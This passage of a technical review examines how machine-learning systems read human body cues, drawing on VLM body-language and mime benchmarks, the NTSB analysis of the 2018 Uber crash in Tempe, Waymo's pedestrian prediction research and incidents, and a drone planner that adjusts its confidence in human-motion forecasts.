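A model that finds the right person and cue must still interpret the cue. *Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) introduces Motion2Mind, a benchmark that tests three abilities separately: detecting a cue, knowing its documented meanings and explaining it in context. The meanings come from *The Dictionary of Body Language*, a popular book by former FBI agent Joe Navarro that lists 407 cues with about five possible meanings each.

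The knowledge test used no images. Models matched a cue, such as crossed arms, with a meaning, such as feeling insecure or threatened, or did the reverse. The larger models agreed with the book more often than four people with training in psychology. The wrong options were deliberately far from the right one in meaning, which made the test easier. The models' training data may also have included the book or summaries of it.

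For the other tests, the team selected 1,022 short clips from films, sitcoms and reality shows. A model receives four seconds of video and, for most tasks, up to a minute of dialogue. In the explanation task, it chooses what a named cue means in that scene. The correct answer is sometimes "invalid", because the cue is visible but has no particular psychological meaning there.

The models were o1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and two of InternVL3, all from 2024 or early 2025. The table gives selected accuracies. In the "Next line" task, the model chooses what a character says after the cue.

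| Who answered | Is the cue present? | Meaningful cues explained | Empty cues recognised | Next line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology experts | 89.0% | 76.3% | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| Non-experts | 92.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| o1 | 45.0% | 64.9% | 50.6% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o | 45.4% | 64.9% | 49.4% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3% | 65.5% | 30.0% | 83.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 66.0% | 29.5% | 81.5% |
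| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.0% | 57.3% | 0.0% | 25.7% |

In Lee and colleagues' results, several models slightly outscored non-experts on meaningful cues, and o1 beat the experts at choosing the next line. This contradicts their statement that models consistently do worse than people across tasks. InternVL3-2B, which is not shown above, scored 95.6% on whether a cue was present, higher than either human group, but the researchers suspect that it nearly always answered "appears". If so, most of the cues were present, and o1, which scored 45%, overlooked many of them. The researchers' examples of missed cues include a smile.

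The overall explanation scores, 69.3% for non-experts and 62.5% for o1, are not comparable either, because people and models answered different mixes of questions. Based on the separate scores for each kind of cue, about five-sixths of the models' questions had a meaningful cue, compared with half or fewer of the questions people answered. On the models' mix, non-experts would have scored about 65%, only 2.5 points above o1. The row for Gemini 1.5 Flash must also contain a mistake, since it lists an overall score of 46.2% but more than 63% on both kinds of cue.

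The large gap on empty cues remains after these corrections. Non-experts recognised 73.3% of them and o1 only 50.6%, while smaller models usually did much worse. In one case, o1 interpreted a person merely sitting forward as showing empathy. The difference is too large to dismiss, even though the human figures come from only 50 clips and some models may avoid "invalid" because it looks like a refusal to answer.

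This tendency would cause many false alarms, because most postures near a road or a robot are unrelated to it. Suppose 10 of 100 people show a meaningful cue and the other 90 show a meaningless one. A model with o1's scores would interpret six or seven of the meaningful cues correctly and wrongly assign meaning to about 44 of the meaningless ones.

Navarro's book is a questionable standard for deciding which cues carry no meaning. Lee and colleagues describe it as a proxy and acknowledge that it draws mainly on Western sources and that researchers dispute what many cues mean. They also found that other books on body language cover many of the same cues. This overlap shows that the list is fairly complete, but not that its interpretations, such as crossed arms indicating insecurity, are correct.

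The team also used Navarro's book to exclude cues it does not list and to limit the possible explanations, so a reasonable interpretation that Navarro omits could not count as correct. Most of the people in the clips are actors, and nobody recorded their real states of mind. As with PIE's intention labels, a high score therefore shows only that a model agrees with observers, in this case Navarro and the annotators.

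### Mimed actions

Mime avoids much of this dispute, because people nearly always agree on what a mimed action is. In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) used motion capture to record two actors miming actions such as shooting a basketball, then transferred the movements to animated characters. With four choices and a blank background, people identified 99.6% of 86 mimed actions. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, identified 52.3%, and GPT-4o Mini 41.9%. Without the choices, people named 89.5% of the actions correctly and Gemini 19.8%.

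All the models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, did almost perfectly on ordinary footage of the same actions, with real objects and settings. But they relied heavily on the setting to recognise the actions. Gemini's accuracy on the mimed actions rose to 68.6% with a fitting background, such as a basketball court, and fell to 37.2% with an unrelated one, such as a living room. People scored at least 98% with either.

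Cho and colleagues also had Gemini describe the movements before answering, then examined its failures. About 80% of the failures began with a wrong description of the movement, and 15% with a wrong interpretation of a correct description.

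## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman, Elaine Herzberg (Fortune, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, but its software never predicted that she would cross. The car recorded its predictions, so the investigators could see how errors in identifying her affected the later steps.

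### Goals assigned by type of object

The automated driving system (ADS) used lidar, radar and cameras to classify objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted several possible paths for each object from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal typical of its class. The system usually assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, and it could assign a bicycle the same goal.

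The automated driving system assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other". It treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it might still predict a crossing from a person's measured velocity if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

Typical goals work like base rates, since most vehicles in a lane follow that lane. But the prediction then depends on the object's label, and in this system a change of label also erased the object's tracking history. The ADS needed at least two lidar positions to calculate a velocity, and after each change it had only one.

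### The last 5.6 seconds

The road's dimensions give an estimate of Herzberg's pace. To reach the car's lane from the median, she had to cross about 6 metres of left-turn lanes and a 4.1-metre through lane. The car's lane was also 4.1 metres wide. She was 3 metres from the median when the radar first detected her, so if the car hit her in the middle of its lane, she walked 9.2 metres in 5.6 seconds, or about 1.6 m/s.

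At that pace, she would have entered the left through lane 3.8 seconds before the impact and the car's lane 1.3 seconds before it. The NTSB places her just inside the left through lane at 3.9 seconds and partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds, which is consistent with a steady walk. The distances in the table are based on this pace.

| Seconds before impact | Distance from median | Label | Predicted path |
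|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 3.0 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 3.7 m | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 5.3 m | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 5.8 m | Vehicle | Along the left through lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 6.0 to 7.8 m | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left through lane |
| 2.6 | 8.0 m | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 8.1 m | Bicycle | Along the left through lane |
| 1.5 | 9.8 m | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
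| 1.2 | 10.3 m | Bicycle | Along the car's lane |

Herzberg is farther across the road in each successive row, but none of the predictions has her moving sideways. Between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, for example, she walked about 1.6 metres, but when the label changed from "other" to "vehicle", the ADS discarded her earlier positions and predicted that she would stay where she was.

Lost tracking history does not fully explain the wrong predictions. The ADS classified the pedestrian as a bicycle from 2.6 seconds until 1.5 seconds before the impact, while she walked nearly 2 metres towards the car's lane. It had a tracking history for her again by 2.5 seconds before the impact, but it kept predicting that she would travel along the left through lane. The goal the ADS assigned to her apparently affected its predictions more than her sideways movement did, although the NTSB cautions that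 the predictions also depended on factors missing from its table.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS treated her as a static object and planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 0.3 seconds later, that plan was no longer possible. The ADS correctly recognised an emergency, but it did so based on a wrong prediction that a bicycle would travel along the car's lane.

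A constant-velocity forecast would have done better. Extending her movement between 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact puts her in the car's lane when the car arrives. At 3.9 seconds, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped in time by braking at a constant 2.7 m/s², much less than the braking in an emergency stop. But to make this forecast, the ADS would have had to connect her positions even though the labels it gave her changed.

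### When the right goal is missing

Bayes' rule shows why more observations may not correct such an error. The NTSB does not give the formula that the ADS used, so this example is invented. Suppose a predictor gives a bicycle a 1% chance of crossing the road and a 99% chance of riding along it. Each sideways movement is ten times as likely if the bicycle is crossing as if it is riding along the road. The probability of crossing rises to 9% after one such movement, 50% after two and 91% after three.

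If the initial probability of crossing is zero, it stays at zero no matter how many sideways movements the predictor detects. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the goals included in the model. A program could check whether any of those goals fits the movement, as a later drone experiment did, but the NTSB describes no such check in Uber's system.

Uber's ADS could still predict a crossing for a person it consistently recognised as a pedestrian, but it never recognised Herzberg as one. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk. But when it describes the design, it links crosswalks to the goals the ADS assigned to pedestrians, not to how the ADS recognised them. In its later analysis, it also treats the wrong labels and the missing goal as separate problems, which is more plausible.

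Uber had reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators said they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and their training covered such encounters. Pedestrians were uncommon on that stretch of road, but a one-day count after the crash found 66, compared with an average of 16,800 northbound vehicles a day.

### Braking, the operator and the company

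The ADS did not brake hard even after it recognised the emergency. Uber defined an emergency as one where avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the ADS suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, to reduce unnecessary braking from false alarms. It did not alert the operator when this second began.

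After that second, the ADS would brake if braking within the limits could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

Removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the collision. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Braking immediately at the permitted rate would have lowered the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. The failure to brake in the preceding seconds mattered more, because gentler braking would have been enough then.

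The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the ADS, rather than the prediction failure, as the probable cause, and attributed her inattention to her phone. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down from about 6 seconds until 1 second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

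The Board also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

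The prediction failure should be treated as a matter of risk assessment, because a developmental system will make mistakes and its safety depends on what happens when it does. Uber had removed two safeguards against such mistakes. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew from two operators to one. It also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

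Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own braking system switched on. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, supports the result. In that test, a standard XC90 either avoided a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

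### Keeping the history

Uber changed the ADS before it resumed road tests in December 2018. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it counted crossing outside a crosswalk as one of a pedestrian's possible goals. Uber also removed the one-second suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

Uber then ran a September 2018 version of the software on a simulation of the crash. According to the NTSB, this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and correctly predicted her path. It began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

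The simulation cannot show how much the preserved history contributed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, notes that the software contained other changes too. The new version labelled Herzberg correctly, so the simulation also did not test whether the software could predict her path while the labels kept changing. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but it was then testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 40 km/h.

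### Changing labels in other systems

Uber's software was still in development in 2018, so its failure is weak evidence about the robotaxis now in service. But other systems have also changed their labels for the same object. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021) found in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* that the most likely label changed for 2.1% of the objects in a large set of driving recordings from the company Lyft. In one case, the software labelled a pedestrian as a car while the person waited beside the recording car to cross.

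The researchers tried smoothing the labels by taking the most common one over half a second, but this corrected only 1 to 3% of the switches because many wrong labels lasted longer. Their model, HAICU, receives the probability of every class at each moment, together with the object's position and movement. If the probabilities change from 55% bicycle and 45% pedestrian to the reverse, the inputs change only slightly and the object's history is kept.

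Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) write in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* that most forecasting models still ignore this kind of uncertainty. They compared HAICU, which uses class probabilities, with Trajectron++, a similar model that does not. On recordings from Tokyo that included those probabilities, HAICU's best-of-five ADE over three seconds was 0.63 metres, compared with 0.72 metres for Trajectron++.

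They also connected both models to a planner in simulated traffic. With eight-second forecasts, the overall driving score was 0.79 with HAICU, 0.72 with constant velocity and 0.55 with Trajectron++. The simulation supplied no class probabilities, so this is not direct evidence that using them improves driving.

Identity swaps between tracked objects also damage forecasts. In a test with artificial swaps, *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems and the Effects of Tracking Noise* (2021) found that forecasts became much worse once the chance of a swap exceeded about 2% per track. *HiMAP* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on identities. Its model stores the positions of everything detected in each past frame, then works backwards from an object's current position and movement to reconstruct where it came from. Its average error was 12% lower than that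 of an established model retrained to work without identities.

These methods preserve evidence about how an object has moved, but a model may still misinterpret it. A learned model has no written list of goals, but it can assign too little probability to a movement that was rare in its training data.

### What reading her posture could have added

A better reading of Herzberg's posture would not by itself have prevented the crash. Even if a pose estimator had correctly detected that she was walking to the right, the ADS could not have linked this to a goal of crossing the road, because it had no such goal for an object it labelled a vehicle, a bicycle or unknown. Pose could have helped indirectly, as evidence that the object was a person. With a stable pedestrian label, the ADS could then have predicted her path from her velocity.

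The camera recordings also provide little early information about her body, because she becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. She looks over her shoulder towards the car about one second later. Investigators who visited the road at night could see much better than the recordings show, but a pose estimator would have had to work from camera or lidar data. When she became visible on camera, the car was about 38 metres from the point of impact. It needed about 41 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits, although slowing down might have given her time to walk clear.

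## Waymo's robotaxis and pedestrians

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, among other cities. Unlike the Uber test car in Tempe, its taxis carry no safety operator, so the car has to correct any wrong prediction about a pedestrian. Waymo has published some research on how its cars process bodily cues, and reporters and federal agencies have documented how the cars behave around pedestrians.

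### What Waymo has published about keypoints

In 2022, Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* described keypoints, such as the positions of a person's joints, as one of the important signals its cars use. A bounding box doesn't show whether a person is sitting or standing, or what their hands are doing, so neural networks in the car use lidar and other sensor data to locate people's joints in three dimensions. They pass the results to the models that predict behaviour.

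Waymo says keypoints help its cars read a traffic controller's hand signals and recognise a person from a single leg emerging from a parked vehicle. It says they also help with people who wait at the edge of a crosswalk and may walk behind the car instead of in front of it. According to Waymo, head direction often indicates where a person plans to go, but in Theisen and colleagues' experiment, people who went on to cross tended to look away from the car.

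The 2022 account contains no measurements, but *Pedestrian Crossing Action Recognition and Trajectory Prediction with 3D Human Keypoints* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) does. It describes a network that takes in two seconds of a pedestrian's positions and keypoints, along with a map and the paths of nearby road users. One part of the network treats the skeleton as a graph, in which bones connect the joints and each joint connects to itself in the next frame. A recurrent network processes the person's path. An attention layer then relates the person to the lanes, signs and other road users. The network outputs the probability that the person is crossing and six possible paths for the next four seconds.

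The researchers also trained the network on extra tasks. In one, they cut the two seconds of keypoints into four pieces, shuffled them, and trained the network to identify which of the 24 possible orders they were in. They shuffled only the pose around the centre of the body, not the centre itself, so the network had to learn how limbs move during a step and couldn't rely on the person's path along the street. In another task, the network predicted where the joints would go next.

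Waymo's own recordings supplied about two million training examples and 918,049 test examples, 30% of which showed someone crossing.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | ADE, closest of six paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not crossing" | 70% | undefined | 0 | – |
| Without keypoints | 95.9% | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.42 m |
| With keypoints | 96.3% | 90.0% | 0.94 | 0.38 m |
| With keypoints and extra training tasks | 98.0% | 94.2% | 0.97 | 0.37 m |

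Adding keypoints reduced the share of wrong answers only from 4.1% to 3.7%, and the extra training tasks then reduced it to 2.0%. Based on the published precision and F1 scores, the share of crossings the network missed fell from about 2.3% to 0.9%. On Waymo's public dataset, which has no crossing labels, keypoints and extra tasks together lowered the average path error from 25 to 24 centimetres.

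These accuracies are higher than any on PIE or JAAD, but the task is easier. Li and colleagues' network classifies whether a person is crossing now, whereas the academic benchmarks require predicting whether the person will be crossing one to two seconds later. A person's position relative to the road largely indicates whether they are crossing now, which is presumably why the network did so well without keypoints.

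Pose should matter most just before someone starts to move, and the paper illustrates this with two selected cases. In one, a person at the roadside stops waving and turns towards the road. The model gives a 29% probability of crossing without keypoints and 61% with them. The researchers write that the skeleton reveals such a change earlier than the path does, but they don't measure how much earlier across the test set.

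In the other case, someone on the road bends down to pick something up, and using keypoints lowers the predicted probability of crossing from 52% to 20%. Li and colleagues suggest that fewer false alarms of this kind could help cars drive assertively but safely. The prediction "not crossing" is correct, but the person is still in the road, so a planner that relied only on the crossing probability would slow down less for someone the car might hit.

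Waymo has published less about its current system. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that the company described an architecture with faster and slower AI models that predict what other road users will do. After a Waymo car hit a child in 2026, federal investigators asked the company what paths its software had predicted and how its cars detect children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

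### One foot in the crosswalk

In December 2024, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist for The Washington Post, reported that Waymo's cars often failed to stop for him at a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) quotes his description of the test. Each time, he stepped onto the white stripes, looked at the car and waited to see whether it would stop. In one week, he recorded more than a dozen cars that drove past.

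Fowler tried to cross in front of a Waymo more than 20 times, and the car stopped about three times in ten, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*. He couldn't work out what made the difference. The cars stopped only sometimes when he crossed with a second person or stuck one foot out. He could make a car stop by darting into the street.

If Fowler made 20 attempts and the cars stopped six times, the true stopping rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. His test still shows that Waymo's cars regularly drove past a pedestrian who was already standing in a crosswalk. The road's speed limit is 35 mph (56 km/h). Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* notes that many human drivers in the video didn't stop either. Fowler did not publish a matching count for them, so his test can't show whether Waymo's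 cars yield less often than people do.

Waymo told Fowler that its cars look for "signals of pedestrian intent", including forward motion, to distinguish a person about to cross from one waiting for somebody. Their response also depends on the speed and distance of other vehicles, and they may not stop if cars in the next lane don't. Waymo did not admit to breaking any law but acknowledged that its cars could interact better with pedestrians.

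Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, whatever a company predicts the pedestrian will do. If he is right about the law, the car mainly needs to know the person's position, which lidar measures far more reliably than intention. Prediction is still useful before the person leaves the kerb. A car travelling at 35 mph needs about 41 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 m/s². If it is closer than that when someone steps out, and has not already slowed, it will have to brake harder.

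Cars in the next lane are a harder problem, because a pedestrian who crosses in front of a stopped robotaxi may walk into the path of a car that has not stopped. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies autonomous vehicle safety, reached the opposite conclusion to Waymo's. He told Fowler that robotaxis could stop conspicuously for people standing in a marked crosswalk to encourage other drivers to stop.

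### When a forecast changes what the pedestrian does

Forward motion is a poor sign of intention in this situation, because a careful pedestrian stops until the car slows down. Lee and colleagues' questionnaire found that people rely mainly on a vehicle's speed and distance when they cross. A car that keeps its speed therefore gives the pedestrian a reason to wait or step back. Her waiting then makes the car's prediction that she would not cross look correct.

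An invented example shows how this could mislead a learned model. Suppose a woman has stepped onto a crosswalk. People like her cross in front of the car 90% of the time if it slows down and 10% of the time if it doesn't. In the recordings used for training, drivers slowed for 30% of such people. A model that ignores what the driver did will learn:

P(cross) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

If the car yields only when the estimated probability of crossing is above 50%, it will drive on when the model's estimate is 34%. Nine in ten people will then wait, so the prediction "will not cross" will be correct 90% of the time. If the company retrains the model on recordings from these drives, the estimate will fall to 10%, even further below the threshold for yielding.

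If the car had instead slowed for everyone, the model would have learned a 90% probability, and "will cross" would also have been correct 90% of the time. The people, their intentions and the accuracy are the same in both versions, so a company that judged its predictor by how often its forecasts came true would find nothing wrong with either version.

A planner can avoid this mistake by using two predictions, one for if the car slows down and one for if it drives on. The first figure, 90%, shows that most of these people want to cross. The second, 10%, is the risk of driving on, which is high enough to justify slowing down. But recordings of ordinary driving give unreliable estimates of both figures because the drivers were already reacting to the pedestrians, as in PIE. A company could get better estimates by randomly varying how early its cars slow, in situations where slowing early and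 slowing late are both safe.

Fowler's test fits the first part of this account, since he was waiting for the cars to slow and they didn't. It is not publicly known whether Waymo's training reinforces the pattern. The cars may also have driven past him for other reasons, such as the traffic in the next lane.

Cars that yield to everyone can also change how pedestrians behave. Scientific American describes a scenario from Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning scholar, in which pedestrians who are certain cars will stop begin to cross even where they don't have the right of way. City centres could then become slow to drive through.

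According to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the change was necessary for expanding in San Francisco. A pedestrian told the newspaper that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front in a crosswalk.

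The two concerns apply to different people. A car can avoid encouraging people to walk out against a red light and still yield to someone already standing in a marked crosswalk. The policy Fowler encountered was less sensible because it rewarded him for darting out and made him wait when he was careful.

### A child between two cars in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video from the car and a school security camera.

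At about 8:30 a.m., the robotaxi dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It turned left onto 24th Street and drove north, empty, at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one by the right rear door, on the side away from the robotaxi. She walked to the front of her vehicle, then hurried between it and a large Chevrolet Suburban to cross the road.

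The car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had almost cleared its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her. The company estimates from its model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked at 8 m/s², the car would have started braking about a quarter of a second earlier than the human driver. A collision at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so the advantage is substantial if the figures are right.

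Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes the human model used in this comparison as a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, which is a higher standard than most real drivers meet. But the comparison covers only the driver's reaction after the girl appeared. It assumes the same starting speed for the human and the robotaxi, and doesn't cover whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly.

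Koopman made this objection in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). He argued that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of a school drop-off or taken another route, and so avoided a panic stop. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

Waymo's own figures allow an estimate of how much a lower speed would have helped. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. For the Waymo car, this reduction was at least 17² − 6² = 253 mph² between the start of braking and the collision. The table applies the same reduction to other starting speeds.

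| Speed when braking began | Speed at contact |
|---|---|
| 15 mph | Stops before reaching her |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 25 mph | 19 mph |

The car would have stopped in time from 15 mph. Waymo's hypothetical attentive driver, who brakes later, would probably have hit her from 15 mph but would have stopped in time from 9 mph. These are rough estimates, because neither agency has published the car's braking record. They also ignore the extra distance a faster car covers before its brakes engage, which would make the last two results worse.

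The speed limit where the car hit the girl was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 12 metres earlier. If the queue was about 35 metres long, driving past it at 15 mph instead of 17 would have taken roughly half a second longer.

No camera or lidar could have detected this girl's posture or keypoints before she appeared, but the location provided other evidence. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The car had also just dropped off a passenger at the school. A predictor could have used these facts to estimate the base rate of a child stepping out between two vehicles, without knowing whether any particular child was there.

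According to NHTSA, the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB places her among cars queued at a stop sign. The difference matters for prediction because people often get in and out of double-parked cars, whereas a queue at a stop sign could be ordinary traffic. The NTSB's version is probably more accurate, since it came later and draws on video. Even so, a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time is likely to contain children.

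Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that companies should judge robotaxi crashes by how a careful and competent driver would have responded to the risk in the same setting. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, defended the speed of the Waymo that hit the girl. He noted that Waymo's cars obey the speed limit in school zones, unlike many drivers, and that a faster car would have hurt her more. Both can be right, because Koopman holds the robotaxi to a stricter standard than the typical driver Riggs compares it with.

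NHTSA is investigating whether the car used "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The answer depends on how the planner responded to that setting, so a faster reaction would not settle it. The NTSB still listed the crash as under investigation in September 2026 and had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA appears not to have closed its evaluation either.

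In November 2026, NHTSA opened a separate query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). School officials in Austin had earlier documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing buses, although Riggs told KQED that Waymo was not entirely at fault in all of them. School bus laws address the same danger as in Santa Monica, a child the driver can't yet see. They require drivers to stop for the bus, so drivers don't have to predict whether a child will run out from behind it.

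### What the injury statistics include

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and were involved in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian. It estimates that human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance, so the reduction is about 93%. Chance alone can't explain the gap, even with a count as small as seven. The exact 95% interval for that count runs from about 3 to 14, and 14 would still be 85% below the human estimate.

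Waymo counts crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires, regardless of who was at fault. The figure for human drivers comes from police records of passenger vehicle crashes in the same cities, excluding freeways. Because some streets are more dangerous than others, Waymo adjusts that figure to reflect where in each city its cars drive most.

It also raises the figure for human drivers to account for injury crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of the total. Waymo acknowledges that this share may vary by city. Without the adjustment, the expected number of crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, and the reduction would still be 89%.

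Outside critics have focused on where the cars drive and on rare, severe crashes. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) concluded that nobody knows yet. The doubt is strongest for deaths, because American roads have a little over one per 100 million miles, so only about three would be expected even in 271 million miles. The evidence in Waymo's favour is much stronger for pedestrian injuries.

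The statistics don't show how much of the improvement comes from reading people's bodily cues. Waymo's cars also sense in every direction at once, keep to the speed limit and never drive drunk or tired. Any of these could prevent many crashes even if the cars predicted pedestrians' intentions poorly.

Injury counts also leave out people who step back to let a car pass. If every pedestrian at Fowler's crosswalk waited for the robotaxi to pass, the injury rate there would be zero, even if the car had failed to yield each time. So a low injury rate is compatible with the complaints about yielding. A 2026 CNN investigation, which SFist summarises, reviewed records of hundreds of incidents, including failures to yield and close calls with schoolchildren and wheelchair users. Waymo replied that such incidents occurred in a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

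Without a count of all close calls, no one can say how common they are. A bill in Arizona would have required companies to report them to regulators, but it did not advance. California instead adopted rules that let the police cite the operators of autonomous vehicles.

### The toddler in Noe Valley

Near misses are also harder to establish than injuries, as a dispute from August 2026 shows. Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco's Noe Valley with his two-year-old daughter when she fell in the crosswalk. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) relays his account from the San Francisco Chronicle. He said a Waymo that had been waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller to get between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He believes it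 could easily have killed her.

Waymo disputes this. The company says its sensors had detected both of them, and the car had stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it.

The distance fits either account. A car that has just pulled away from a stop sign at 10 km/h needs less than a metre to stop once its brakes engage, so four metres would have been enough whether the car was already responding to the girl or responded only to Fisher and the stroller. Because Fisher stepped in, nobody could see what the car would otherwise have done. Similarly, when a pedestrian steps back, the evidence that she wanted to cross is lost.

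Fisher said the car displayed a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but that he did not wait to see whether it would stop. He had a second or two to predict what the car would do, and a mistake could have killed his daughter. A record of the car's speed, matched to video of the stroller, would show whether the car had begun to slow before he reacted.

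## A drone that measures how well its model fits a person

A robot can compare its forecasts with what a person does and become more cautious when the two disagree. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used this check in a quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, that shares a room with someone walking. The drone's model assumes that the person takes a short route to a known place. But she may walk around a coffee spill or head for a destination that the model doesn't include.

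The drone checks its model using β, the number in the noisily rational model that sets how consistently a person picks the best action. Fisac and colleagues have the drone estimate β during the flight instead of fixing it in advance. They treat β as a measure of how well the model explains the person's movement, not of how rational the person is.

### Observe, update, predict, plan

The drone's software repeats four steps:

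1. **Observe.** Motion-capture cameras measure the person's position, and the software works out the step she has just taken.
2. **Update β.** The software keeps a weight for each of about ten possible values of β. It uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of values that made this step likely and lower the others.
3. **Predict.** For each β, it calculates how likely every possible next step is, then repeats this from each position she might reach. The result is a map of probabilities for each future moment.
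4. **Plan.** It looks for a path to the drone's goal that avoids places where the person is too likely to be.

The value of a step depends on how much it lengthens her route to the goal. With distance measured in metres, a step that adds 10 centimetres is worth 0.1 less than a direct one. If β is 10, she is 37% (e⁻¹) as likely to take it as the direct step. If β is 0.05, she is almost equally likely to take either, so the forecast spreads out in every direction.

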